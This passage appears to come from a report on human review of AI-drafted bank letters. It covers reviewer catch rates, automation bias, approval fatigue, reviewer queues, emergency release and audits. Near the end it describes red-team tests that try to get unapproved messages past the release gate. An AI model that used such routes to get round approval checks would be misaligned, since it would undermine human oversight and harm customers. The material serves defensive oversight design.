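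But nobody approves the individual payments. If base salaries come to $1 million and the margin is 5%, the agent could overpay by $50,000 without exceeding the maximum. If it swapped two employees' salaries, the total would not change, so a separate check would have to catch the mistake. The company's account describes how the limits work but doesn't give the payroll's error rate.

The signature also proves less than it does for a single letter. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a signed credential proves that a key delegated authority, but not that a person intended the particular action that followed. More cryptography can't prove that intent. The paper recommends either involving a person in consequential actions or formally proving that each action falls within the original instruction. Formal proof is realistic for an instruction like "pay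 no more than $1,050,000" but not for "write a fair letter".

Limits on an approval work best when they allow little to vary. Under EU payment rules, once a payer has confirmed a series of payments, the bank can skip the usual confirmation for later ones if the amount and payee stay the same. It can also skip confirmation for payees on a list that the payer has confirmed. Kodathala and colleagues' design lets an approver permit "similar" actions in which only the amount, up to a cap, and some short free text may change. The recipient can never change, and the permission has a maximum number of uses, a maximum total and an expiry.

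The bank could use such limits for small refunds. A manager might authorise up to 100 refunds a day of no more than $25 each, payable only to the account that paid the fee. At most, the bank would wrongly refund $2,500 a day, and the manager can understand that risk before signing. A daily limit on credit refusals would cap the number of wrong letters but would not correct any of them, and it would not satisfy a law that requires a person to approve each output. The bank still has to approve those letters one at a time.

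## How often human reviewers catch the errors

An approval record can prove that employee 2207 approved a letter, but not that the employee noticed a wrong reason in its second paragraph. The bank's calculations have so far used a reviewer catch rate of 60% for harmful errors. In the two experiments closest to the bank's situation, people caught only about a third of errors in one and about a seventh in the other.

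### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The nearest parallel to the bank's letters is a simulation by Biro and colleagues, which the journal npj Digital Medicine published in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics around Baltimore and Washington each received 18 patient messages, with an AI-written reply to each one. They could edit a reply before "sending" it. The researchers had planted an error in four of the drafts, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

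- a misspelled drug name;
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a reply that overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors reviewed four faulty AI drafts, and 13 to 15 of them missed each error. Only five doctors noticed the error in a child's case, which was among the most often missed. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four.

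Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so many must have changed something else in the draft and left the error in. A bank that counts edits as a sign of careful reading could therefore be badly misled. Most of the doctors said they trusted the drafts (90%) and called them safe to use (75%).

The study was small, all the doctors worked for one hospital system, and the patients were fictitious, so nobody would have come to harm. If seven of 20 doctors catch an error, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 57%. The study also had no group writing replies without AI, so some of these doctors might have missed the blood clot on their own. Biro and colleagues suggest that doctors grew less vigilant because most drafts were fine. If so, the bank's reviewers may do worse, because only 3% of its top-tier letters were faulty,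 compared with 22% of the drafts in the study.

### What editing a draft involves

An earlier study, reported in 2024 by the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham, examined the risk of sending AI-written replies to patients unedited. OpenAI's GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented questions from cancer patients. Six radiation oncologists judged that 7.1% of the replies could put the patient at risk if sent unedited and that 0.6% could put the patient at risk of death, usually because the reply did not urge the patient to get care immediately. The doctors' edited replies were closer in length and content to GPT-4's drafts than to the replies the doctors wrote unaided. The doctors may have kept useful explanations from the drafts, or they may not have thought to add what the drafts left out.

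AI drafts have improved since GPT-4. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written them. Drafts from the hospital software company Epic averaged 2.95 out of 5, while drafts from a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4.39 and seemed to need much less editing. The study did not measure editing time or establish that the drafts were safe.

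*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth, 2026) estimates the editing burden with software that compares a draft, sentence by sentence, with the reply a clinician actually wrote and counts what the clinician would have to add or delete. By this measure, the best models would save about a quarter of the editing, and a colleague's reply used as a draft would save 24%. A good deal of editing therefore reflects one clinician's preferences rather than errors.

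The drafts' omissions are more worrying. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special instructions or training did so in 2%. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives the example of a 32-year-old woman on an acid reflux drug who complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft discussed diet, and a doctor replaced it with a question about whether she might be pregnant. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is true will pass such a draft. Dartmouth also warns that editing may take longer than writing from scratch, though the researchers have not yet timed this.

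Clinicians in real clinics appear to be much more selective than the doctors in Biro's study. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, including live trials in which staff used only 12% to 20% of the drafts at first. In one of these trials, staff sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In another, doctors spent longer reading and no less time replying. But these clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, and many of the GPT-4 drafts were visibly poor. The bank's reviewer, by contrast, has a polished letter to check, with others waiting, and must either approve it or send it back.

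### When people follow wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before language models, and a mammography experiment found a strong effect. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the supposed AI rating was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from about 80% to 20%, and the share for very experienced readers fell from 82% to 46%.

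Language models have the same effect, even on people trained to evaluate their output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment. If the errors affected only those three cases, scores on them fell by about 28 points on average. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

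Other studies found milder effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue images. They abandoned a correct first judgement after wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), and corrected a wrong one after good advice in 29. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people at the United States Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public, and credited their training in decision-making.

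Reviewers probably can't tell when an AI draft is misleading them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. The 65 who improved and the 26 who got worse both rated the AI as more influential than the other students did. Asking the bank's reviewers whether the drafts mislead them would therefore reveal little.

### Approving what a coding agent asks

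Anthropic reports that programmers who use its AI agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because most requests are harmless. At the bank, 97% of top-tier letters contain no harmful error, so a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. A reviewer who caught 60% of the errors would approve 98.2%, and one who caught 30% would approve 99.1%. These rates are so close that the bank could hardly use them to tell a good reviewer from a poor one.

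Anthropic also tested this directly in a coding study with 1,053 hired professional testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The software that now replaces most permission requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

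The company was promoting that software when it published the results. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they may well have taken less care than someone who was. That is less likely to explain the decline over a session, since they had as little at stake at the start as at the end. The decline suggests that the bank should consider when in the day someone reads a letter, as well as who reads it.

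Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but 3% of its individual permission requests. They may disagree with more of the plans, but they may also review plans more carefully, because a plan is a natural place to stop and think and users see them far less often.

### Refusals signed in seconds

The best-known allegation of approval without review concerns Cigna, an American health insurer. Its software, PxDx, checked whether the diagnosis on a claim matched the tests or treatment billed. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023) reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, published by the newsroom ProPublica, that company doctors signed the resulting refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. According to internal documents, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds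 on each. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told the reporters. Cigna disputed the account and described PxDx as a simple tool for matching codes.

PxDx is much cruder than a language model, but the approval step is the same. At 1.2 seconds a letter, one person could approve the bank's 500 top-tier letters in ten minutes instead of 50 hours. A release gate would have accepted every PxDx refusal because an authorised doctor had approved each one, and only the times in the approval records would have looked odd.

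A reviewer who does read carefully may be penalized for being slow. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who reviewed cases that Cigna nurses had prepared. Day said she kept finding the wrong name, body part or disease in the files. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Cigna tracked how long its doctors took, and Day said her bosses told her to work faster or risk being fired. Her account is one side of a dispute, but it fits what employers should expect if they measure reviewers' speed and not their accuracy.

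Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna 2025.05.23 JOINT SCHEDULING REPORT* (2025), the plaintiffs accuse the company of denying thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to proceed at the end of March 2025. He dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to the six named plaintiffs, but let them amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The ruling was on a motion to dismiss, which tests whether a complaint states a valid legal claim, not whether its facts are true. Hilton's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* incorrectly calls it a partial summary judgment.

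In August 2026 the two sides were still collecting evidence, so the California court had not yet decided whether the doctors' clicks amounted to a medical review. Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, and its witnesses were to testify once for both this case and a similar class action in Connecticut, according to *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp 2026.08.24 JOINT STIPULATION* (2026).

### The bank's sums again

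If reviewers catch only 30% of the roughly 15 harmful errors in a day's top-tier letters, which is close to the rate among Biro's doctors, 10.5 errors go out instead of six. This adds $112,500 a day in losses.

Under the break-even rule, even the poorer review is worth doing, since it costs $15 per letter and prevents an average loss of $225. The case is weaker for lower-risk letters. Reviewing a letter about a disputed charge costs $5 and would now save $9, but if reviewers were no better than Anthropic's testers, it would save only about $4, less than the cost of the review.

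What a second reviewer adds at each catch rate depends on how far the two miss different errors:

| Each reviewer alone catches | Errors out with one reviewer | With two who miss errors independently | With two, if the second catches 10% of what the first missed | With two who miss the same errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 2.4 | 5.4 | 6 |
| 30% | 10.5 | 7.35 | 9.45 | 10.5 |

Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how much such misses overlap, though they compare people with a program. The program allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only six of those 116, or about 5%, compared with nearly 15% of the commands the program blocked. Together, the program and the testers would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the program's 89.0% alone. Six refusals are too few to conclude much from, but the pattern makes sense if the commands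 that software misses also look harmless to a tired programmer.

### Which remedies work

The most popular proposal is for reviewers to decide before seeing the AI's answer, because someone who has already reached a view should notice when the AI disagrees. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 70 American doctors. Those who assessed each case before consulting a version of GPT-4 scored 82%, and those who consulted it from the start scored 85%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's answer first did significantly better, by about nine points.

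This is discouraging but not decisive, because the trial included no planted errors and the model alone scored at least as well as either group, so the doctors had little to gain from resisting it. The transcripts also suggested that a doctor's initial answer influenced the model, even though it had instructions to analyse each case independently. So if the bank has reviewers enter the decision and reason before they see the letter, it should keep those entries away from any model.

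Requiring written reasons has a mixed record. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which people had to consider why an AI suggestion might be wrong. This significantly reduced overreliance, but the methods that worked best also annoyed people most. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three ways of forcing people to think first did not reduce bias. A reviewer who has to justify 70 approvals a day will soon paste in the same sentence each time. The bank might do better to ask for one fact from the customer's file that a program can check, such as the income figure the credit team used.

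Highlighted sources can mislead reviewers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

A citation that appears to support a wrong AI answer seems to make doctors much more likely to give up a right one. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had started out right, the doctor kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only eight of 23 if at least one did. These groups are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, so some of the questions may just have been harder.

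Having reviewers do the highlighting themselves may not help. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) tested steps that made people read the source first, highlight it or write their own answer, and *Who Does What?* (2026) cites that work as a sign that such steps can even worsen automation bias. *AI Watchdog* points to five studies with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For a credit refusal, the screen should therefore show the credit team's recorded reason beside the reason in the letter, so that reviewers can compare them in seconds. The bank's own software should choose what to show, because a model that got the case wrong will probably pick a passage that supports its mistake.

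*Planted errors* are meant to counter people's tendency to overlook what they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading letters is a different task, so the effect may differ. Planting five faulty letters a day would raise the share of letters with errors only from 3% to 4%, which is too little to matter. Planting fifty would raise it to about 12% but add five hours of reading a day.

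Planted errors are more useful for measuring how often reviewers catch errors. Planting a hundred over a month would measure the catch rate to within about ten percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 30%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as wrong figures, and the release gate must block any letter containing one, even if someone approves it.

*A minimum viewing time* would stop reviewers from approving a letter every 1.2 seconds, but it can't make them read. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that wrong advice led people to abandon correct judgements about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, although the resulting errors were larger under pressure. A one-minute minimum is still worth having as a backstop, and it would add almost no time to the bank's reviews, since a proper review takes six minutes.

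The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They were less likely to correct a wrong label if correcting it took extra work. The bank's strict gate creates this problem, because changing one word cancels the approval and sends the letter through review again. A reviewer with 30 letters waiting has a reason to let a slightly wrong sentence through. The bank could make corrections easier by letting the reviewer type them in directly and moving the new draft to the front of the queue.

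An automated check before human review has the best support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw a note on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a red, amber or green light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the note. Also, a light that is red half the time gets more attention than one that is nearly always green.

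Reviewers at the bank may read an output less carefully once an automated check has passed it. Suppose the check removes half of the 15 errors before review. If reviewers still catch 60% of the rest, only three get out. If they relax and catch 20%, six get out, as many as before the bank bought the check.

### Does required review give false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people to oversee algorithms, which people do badly, according to the evidence. Green argues that requiring oversight can do harm by making a doubtful system seem acceptable, so that an agency adopts it. When the system goes wrong, the employee who approved the output gets the blame instead of the vendor or the officials who chose the system.

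Suppose the bank's managers accept a cheaper model with an error rate of 6% instead of 3%, because a person checks every letter. The model now makes 30 errors a day, and reviewers who catch 30% of them miss 21. With no reviewers, the better model would have let out 15. Customers are worse off because the managers overestimated how many errors reviewers would catch.

Green would have agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm. Green does not conclude that the decision should be left to software. Green's requirements are sound, and a bank can largely meet them by measuring how often its reviewers catch errors and choosing its model as if nobody would check the letters.

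Green's point about blame is harder to answer. Defenders of named approval reply that people take more care when they are answerable for the result. This is plausible, and judges evidently believe it about lawyers. But it can only work if the approver has the time and authority to refuse. An employee who must approve a letter every 30 seconds has neither, and should not be the only person held responsible.

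### Do people still add anything?

Others would drop routine human review because models now outperform the reviewers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 doctors worked on written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) lists two later trials, including Everett and colleagues', in which doctors with AI again did no better than the AI alone. Chanda and colleagues' results imply something similar. The AI was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three doctors rated, while doctors using it finished at 82.6% across the whole study.

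Reviewers can also spoil good work. If *h* is the chance that a reviewer introduces a harmful error into a letter that had none, review reduces the number of errors only when

*p* × *d* > (1 − *p*) × *h*,

where *p* is again the model's error rate and *d* the share of errors the reviewer catches. With *p* at 3% and *d* at 30%, review does more harm than good once reviewers spoil about 0.9% of the good letters. If a better model cuts *p* to 0.3%, the limit falls to 0.09%, or roughly one letter in 1,100. As models improve, then, a reviewer has to be more and more careful merely to avoid making things worse.

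This argument is strong for tasks like those in the trials, where the doctor and the model were given the same written case. It is weaker where the reviewer has information the model lacks. A bank employee may remember that the credit team reversed a decision an hour ago, or may telephone a customer whose file makes no sense. The formula also counts all errors equally, whatever their consequences, and treats them as arriving one at a time. An attack or a faulty update can put the same error into hundreds of letters. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors would very likely notice it at least once in the first ten of those letters, if each letter gives an independent chance of catching it. The rule that an edited letter needs a new approval also limits the harm reviewers can do.

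Some decisions should also be left to a person for reasons other than accuracy. A law may require a clinician to decide, or a customer may want someone they can ask to reconsider. Those reasons don't justify making people click through hundreds of routine requests. Anthropic's own test provides about as strong evidence against human approval as any, but the company still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

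## Running the system: queues, emergencies and audits

The bank's figures so far allow six minutes to read a top-tier letter. A reviewer who also opens the customer's file, enters the decision and main reason before seeing the draft, corrects mistakes and authenticates will need about 12 minutes. At that rate, 500 reviews a day take 100 hours. After breaks, meetings and training, one person might have six hours a day for reviewing, so 17 people, with 102 hours between them, could just cover the work.

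The longer review costs $30 a letter instead of $15, but it is still well worth the money because it prevents an average loss of $225 a letter, even if reviewers catch only 30% of errors. Reviewing all 10,000 messages would not be worth the money. At two minutes for a routine message, four for an account letter and 12 for a top-tier one, it would take 500 hours a day, or 84 people with almost no time to spare. If the bank adds only the 500 letters about disputed charges to its reviews, it needs another 33 hours a day, or six more people.

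### Why 17 reviewers are too few

Seventeen reviewers would be busy 98% of the time, leaving only 2% to clear any queue that forms. Letters would arrive every 43 seconds on average, but sometimes several would arrive together, and some would take half an hour to review.

For one reviewer, with letters arriving at random and review times that vary widely, the average wait before a review begins is

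*s* × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *s* is the average time per review and *u* is the share of the time that the reviewer is busy. With 12-minute reviews, a letter waits 12 minutes on average if the reviewer is busy half the time. At 83% the wait is an hour, and at 98% it is about ten hours. The wait grows so steeply because the formula divides by the reviewer's idle time, which falls from 17% to 2%.

A team that shares one queue does much better, because each letter goes to whoever is free first. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the formula for this case in 1917, for telephone exchanges. For the bank it gives these long-run averages:

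| Reviewers | Share of time busy | Average wait before review | If one reviewer is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 98% | 33 minutes | The backlog grows by 20 letters a day |
| 18 | 93% | 6 minutes | The wait rises to 33 minutes |
| 20 | 83% | 1 minute | The wait rises to 2 or 3 minutes |

Like illness, corrected letters and false alarms would overwhelm a team of 17. Giving 50 corrected letters a day a five-minute second review would add more than four hours of work, and the team has only two hours to spare. False alarms would be worse. A classifier as accurate as the Thai hospital's best model would hold about 1,760 harmless messages a day. Dismissing each in two minutes would take 59 hours, which is the work of ten more people.

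Three extra reviewers, each working eight hours at $150 an hour, would cost the bank $3,600 a day. With 15 harmful errors a day at $25,000 each, raising the catch rate by one percentage point saves $3,750 a day. The bank should therefore hire the 20 reviewers, since a one-point improvement from the spare capacity would cover the extra cost.

### What a long queue tempts people to do

Suppose the bank keeps 17 reviewers anyway. If they cut each review from 12 minutes to ten, they will be busy 82% of the time and the queue will almost disappear. A manager could shorten the queue by the same amount by moving 75 letters a day into the automatic tier. Waiting times would improve either way, but they wouldn't reveal the errors missed in the unread letters. If reviewers catch 30% of errors, leaving those 75 letters unread adds nearly $17,000 a day in losses. Approving letters in bulk, as Cigna's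 doctors allegedly did with refusals, would clear the queue even faster.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call this problem "oversight saturation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government. They warn that saturation can be present long before anything visibly goes wrong. Their main remedy is a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer, set separately for each risk tier and period. When the work exceeds that limit, the organisation must slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers.

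They suggest no number, so each organisation has to find its own. The bank might start with 25 top-tier letters per person per day, which is the load for a team of 20. Once everyone has reached the limit, the remaining letters wait until the next day. The writer also stops drafting letters that no customer is waiting for, such as the results of credit reviews the bank began itself. A second limit should cap how long reviewers work without a break, because Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands the longer they went on.

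Reid and colleagues propose that managers track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, the time spent on each item, how often reviewers escalate a case or override the system, and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. The age of the queue is misleading by itself because reviewers can lower it by skimming. If the queue's age and the time per item fall together, managers should suspect skimming.

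The bank should compare the planted-error results from quiet and busy days. Reid and colleagues propose a similar test using past cases. People first judge each case with plenty of time, and the organisation then measures how many of the same problems reviewers catch under a normal workload. If the bank's reviewers caught 50% of planted errors on a quiet Tuesday and 30% at the end of the month, the month-end rush would cost the bank about $75,000 a day.

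### When nobody answers in time

A timeout limits how long a draft can wait for review. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lists approval steps without timeouts or escalation paths as a common mistake, because work can then stall indefinitely. AWS recommends that when the time runs out, the system notify other reviewers, escalate to management or fall back on a safe default, usually blocking the action.

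The system should never send a letter because its review has timed out. If it did, letters would go out unreviewed on the busiest days, and anyone able to flood the queue with drafts could get a harmful one released unread. After two hours, the bank might offer the letter to reviewers in another team, and after four, alert a manager who can reassign staff. If nobody has approved it by the end of the day, the release service keeps holding it and sends the customer a pre-approved note saying the answer will take another day.

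Such a note doesn't help when the law sets a deadline for the answer itself. The manager then has to find a qualified reviewer before the deadline, because the letter must not go out late or without the required approval.

Drafts also need to be stored safely while they await review. AWS warns that on AgentCore, its service for running agents, an agent that stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer loses its session after 15 minutes. The bank's writer avoids this by leaving each draft in the draft store instead of waiting for a reviewer.

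### Messages that do harm by being late

If a thief is using a customer's account, a late warning costs money. The break-even rule for review needs an extra term in such cases. If *h* is the average loss per hour of delay and *w* is the time that review adds, review pays only when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *w*.

Suppose that 2% of the bank's fraud warnings to businesses are mistaken, and that each mistake costs $10,000 because the business stops paying its suppliers. Reviewers who catch 30% of the mistakes save an average of $60 per warning, twice the cost of the review. But if thieves steal an average of $1,200 an hour, a 12-minute review lets them steal another $240, so the warnings should go out automatically.

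The bank can make this fairly safe by having a person approve the template once. Software fills in the amount, time and payee from the transaction record, and sends the warning only to the phone number on file. The model adds no text of its own. The template should contain no link, because customers who get used to links in fraud warnings are easier to deceive with fake warnings.

Other urgent messages need judgement, such as a reply to a customer who says they can't buy food until the bank unblocks their card. These can go to the front of the queue. When all 20 reviewers are busy, one finishes about every 36 seconds, so an urgent letter waits less than a minute before its review begins. Hospital laboratories accept a similar short delay to confirm dangerous test results. Priority stops working if staff start marking everything urgent, and it doesn't help if no reviewer is on duty overnight.

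### An emergency release for the bank

*Emergency release* is a restricted, logged way to release an output without the normal approval when waiting would do more harm. Suppose the bank discovers at 2 a.m. that a fault will make it collect 300 customers' mortgage payments twice at 6 a.m. The model drafts a warning, but the compliance reviewers don't start until 8 a.m. A duty manager reads the draft, checks it against the fault report and authorises its release.

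The message still passes through the release service, which checks the text, the recipients and the manager's signature as usual. The emergency changes only who may approve. The bank can build four limits into the service:

- *Named holders.* Five duty managers have this power, each with a personal credential. There is no shared emergency password for an agent or a colleague to find.
- *Narrow scope.* The power covers warnings about fraud, payment faults and danger to a customer. It never covers credit refusals, replies to complaints or anything the law reserves for a particular professional. Each use covers one text and one list of recipients.
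- *An alert.* The head of compliance and a second manager immediately receive the full message, so they can send a correction if it is wrong.
- *Review afterwards.* By the end of the next working day, someone other than the sender decides whether the emergency was real and the message accurate. If nobody has done this within three days, the service suspends that holder's power.

### How hospitals use their emergency access

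Many hospital record systems have a comparable override, called "break-the-glass" access, which lets a clinician open a record that the software would normally keep closed. Yeng, Nweke and colleagues (2021) explain in *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* that wrongly keeping staff out of a record can make a patient worse or even lead to death. American health-data rules require an emergency access procedure, according to eCFR's *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards*. Staff must usually give a reason, and the system automatically logs their access for later review, according to *A Portable, Patient-Possessed Health Record*. The override lets staff read records, not send messages, so the main danger is to privacy, but it does show how staff use an emergency override over several years.

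Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined a hospital's access logs and found that exceptions to the normal access rules were too frequent and widespread to count as exceptions. Nobody could realistically audit them, because the log was huge and many of the recorded reasons were stock phrases or gave no useful information.

Patients in Australia can restrict access to their national health record, but clinics can override the restriction if there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The national audit office, ANAO, found that monthly uses of this emergency access rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. The patient had set a restriction in only 8.2% of cases, and in the rest, staff declared an emergency to open a record that was already open to them. The agency that runs the system asked for an explanation of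 every use, but some providers never replied. Some replies suggested a breach of the law, but the agency had not reported any of these to the privacy regulator.

That regulator later surveyed 150 general practices and 150 pharmacies. All had used the function in 2022, yet 65% of those that answered the question said they had not, according to OAIC's *My Health Record Emergency Access*. Fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. More than 63% gave no reason that matched the function's intended purpose, but this probably doesn't indicate widespread abuse. The figure seems to include the 31% who said they didn't use the function at all, and many others had the patient's consent. Just 5% gave only unauthorised reasons.

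Each of those uses had triggered an automatic alert to the agency that runs the system, but most of the clinics and pharmacies still didn't know about them. The bank's alert should therefore go to someone in the bank who has to respond to it.

Requiring a reason achieves little if nobody reads it. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* covers more than four million medication warnings that staff overrode at two Saudi hospitals. Staff gave no reason for 37.7% of them and chose "physician approved override" for another 43.3%. Of the 13,461 reasons they typed themselves, 68% were nonsense, such as "CCCC". The bank would do better to ask its duty managers for facts that someone can check, such as when the harm will begin and which reviewer they tried to call.

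Limiting the scope of emergency access looks more promising. In Australia, emergency access to a record lasts for up to five days, according to the Australian Digital Health Agency, which is far longer than most emergencies. *An Extended Consent-Based Access Control Framework* (2026) proposes a design that opens only the records relevant to the emergency. Restricting too many records also encourages overuse, because staff then need emergency ("break-the-glass") access for ordinary work. AMA's *Are “Break-the-Glass” functions required for employee EHR access?* advises health systems to put this barrier on the records of employees who are also patients only when those employees ask for it.

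Overuse can also show where the normal process is too slow. When staff at the hospital Rostad and Edsberg studied did give informative reasons, the researchers could use them to work out how to meet the same needs without exceptions. If the bank's duty managers send the same kind of warning three times in a month, the bank should approve a template for that kind of warning and remove the warning from the emergency list.

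### Trying to get past the gate

The bank should regularly test its own rule by trying to send an unapproved message from every account through every channel. A tester writes a harmless letter to a mailbox the bank owns, then tries to send it as the writer, the classifier, an approver, an administrator and each old script that still has a key. The tester tries each account with email, chat, text message, calendar invitation, shared document, web form and browser. Ten accounts and seven channels require 70 attempts, and a program can run most of them overnight.

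Other tests go through the release service. The tester changes a word after approval, presents an expired approval, uses the same approval twice, submits a draft with no tier, and switches off the classifier to see whether drafts still go out.

A test succeeds only if no message arrives and staff receive an alert. The tester has to check the mailbox as well as the log, because a gateway left in log-only mode would record the message but still deliver it. The bank should repeat the tests whenever it changes a permission, adds a tool or updates the release service, since with quarterly tests alone a new hole could go unnoticed for three months.

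The bank can't test a route it doesn't know about, so it should also ask its email and text-message providers which credentials sent anything in the past month, and investigate any it doesn't recognise.

### Matching every letter to its approval

A separate audit starts from the letters that went out. The list has to come from the email provider and the printer, because a letter that bypassed the release service won't appear in that service's log. For each high-consequence letter, software finds the approval record, recalculates the hash, and checks that the approver had the right authority at the time. It also looks for any approval that released two letters.

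A program can check all 500 letters every day, so sampling is unnecessary. Hospitals have a much harder task. *Explanation-Based Auditing* (2011) reports that the University of Michigan Health System collected more than four million access records in one week. It proposes using software to work out why each access occurred, so that people examine only the unexplained ones. According to *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross Provider Health Data* (2026), this method could explain more than 94% of accesses. At Michigan's volume, that would still leave people about 240,000 accesses to examine each week.

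Every high-consequence letter from the bank should have a normal or emergency approval, so even one without either is an incident that someone must investigate. But the bank's software audits only letters that the classifier put in the top tier. If the classifier filed "Yes, that's right" as routine, the software won't check whether it was approved.

### Sampling what went out unread

About 9,000 of the bank's messages go out automatically each day, and the only way to find out how many are wrong is to have people read some of them. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *E*, with 95% confidence, the bank needs a random sample of about

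*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *E*².

If the bank expects an error rate of 1% and wants to know it to within half a percentage point, *n* is about 1,520. The sample would contain about 15 wrong messages, and the bank could conclude that the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.5%. Reading the messages at three minutes each would take 76 hours, or about three and a half hours per working day for a month. Halving the margin would require four times as many messages.

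The formula assumes the auditors find every error in the sample. If they catch only 60%, they find nine of the 15 and report an error rate of 0.6%. Auditors need more time per message than ordinary reviewers, and a second person should read at least some of the messages independently.

The same sample is nearly useless for measuring under-tiering. A classifier that misfiles 1% of top-tier messages sends five a day into the automatic stream. A sample of 1,520 would contain fewer than one of them on average, and there is a 43% chance it would contain none. Even if the auditors found none, the true number could be as high as 18 a day by the rule of three.

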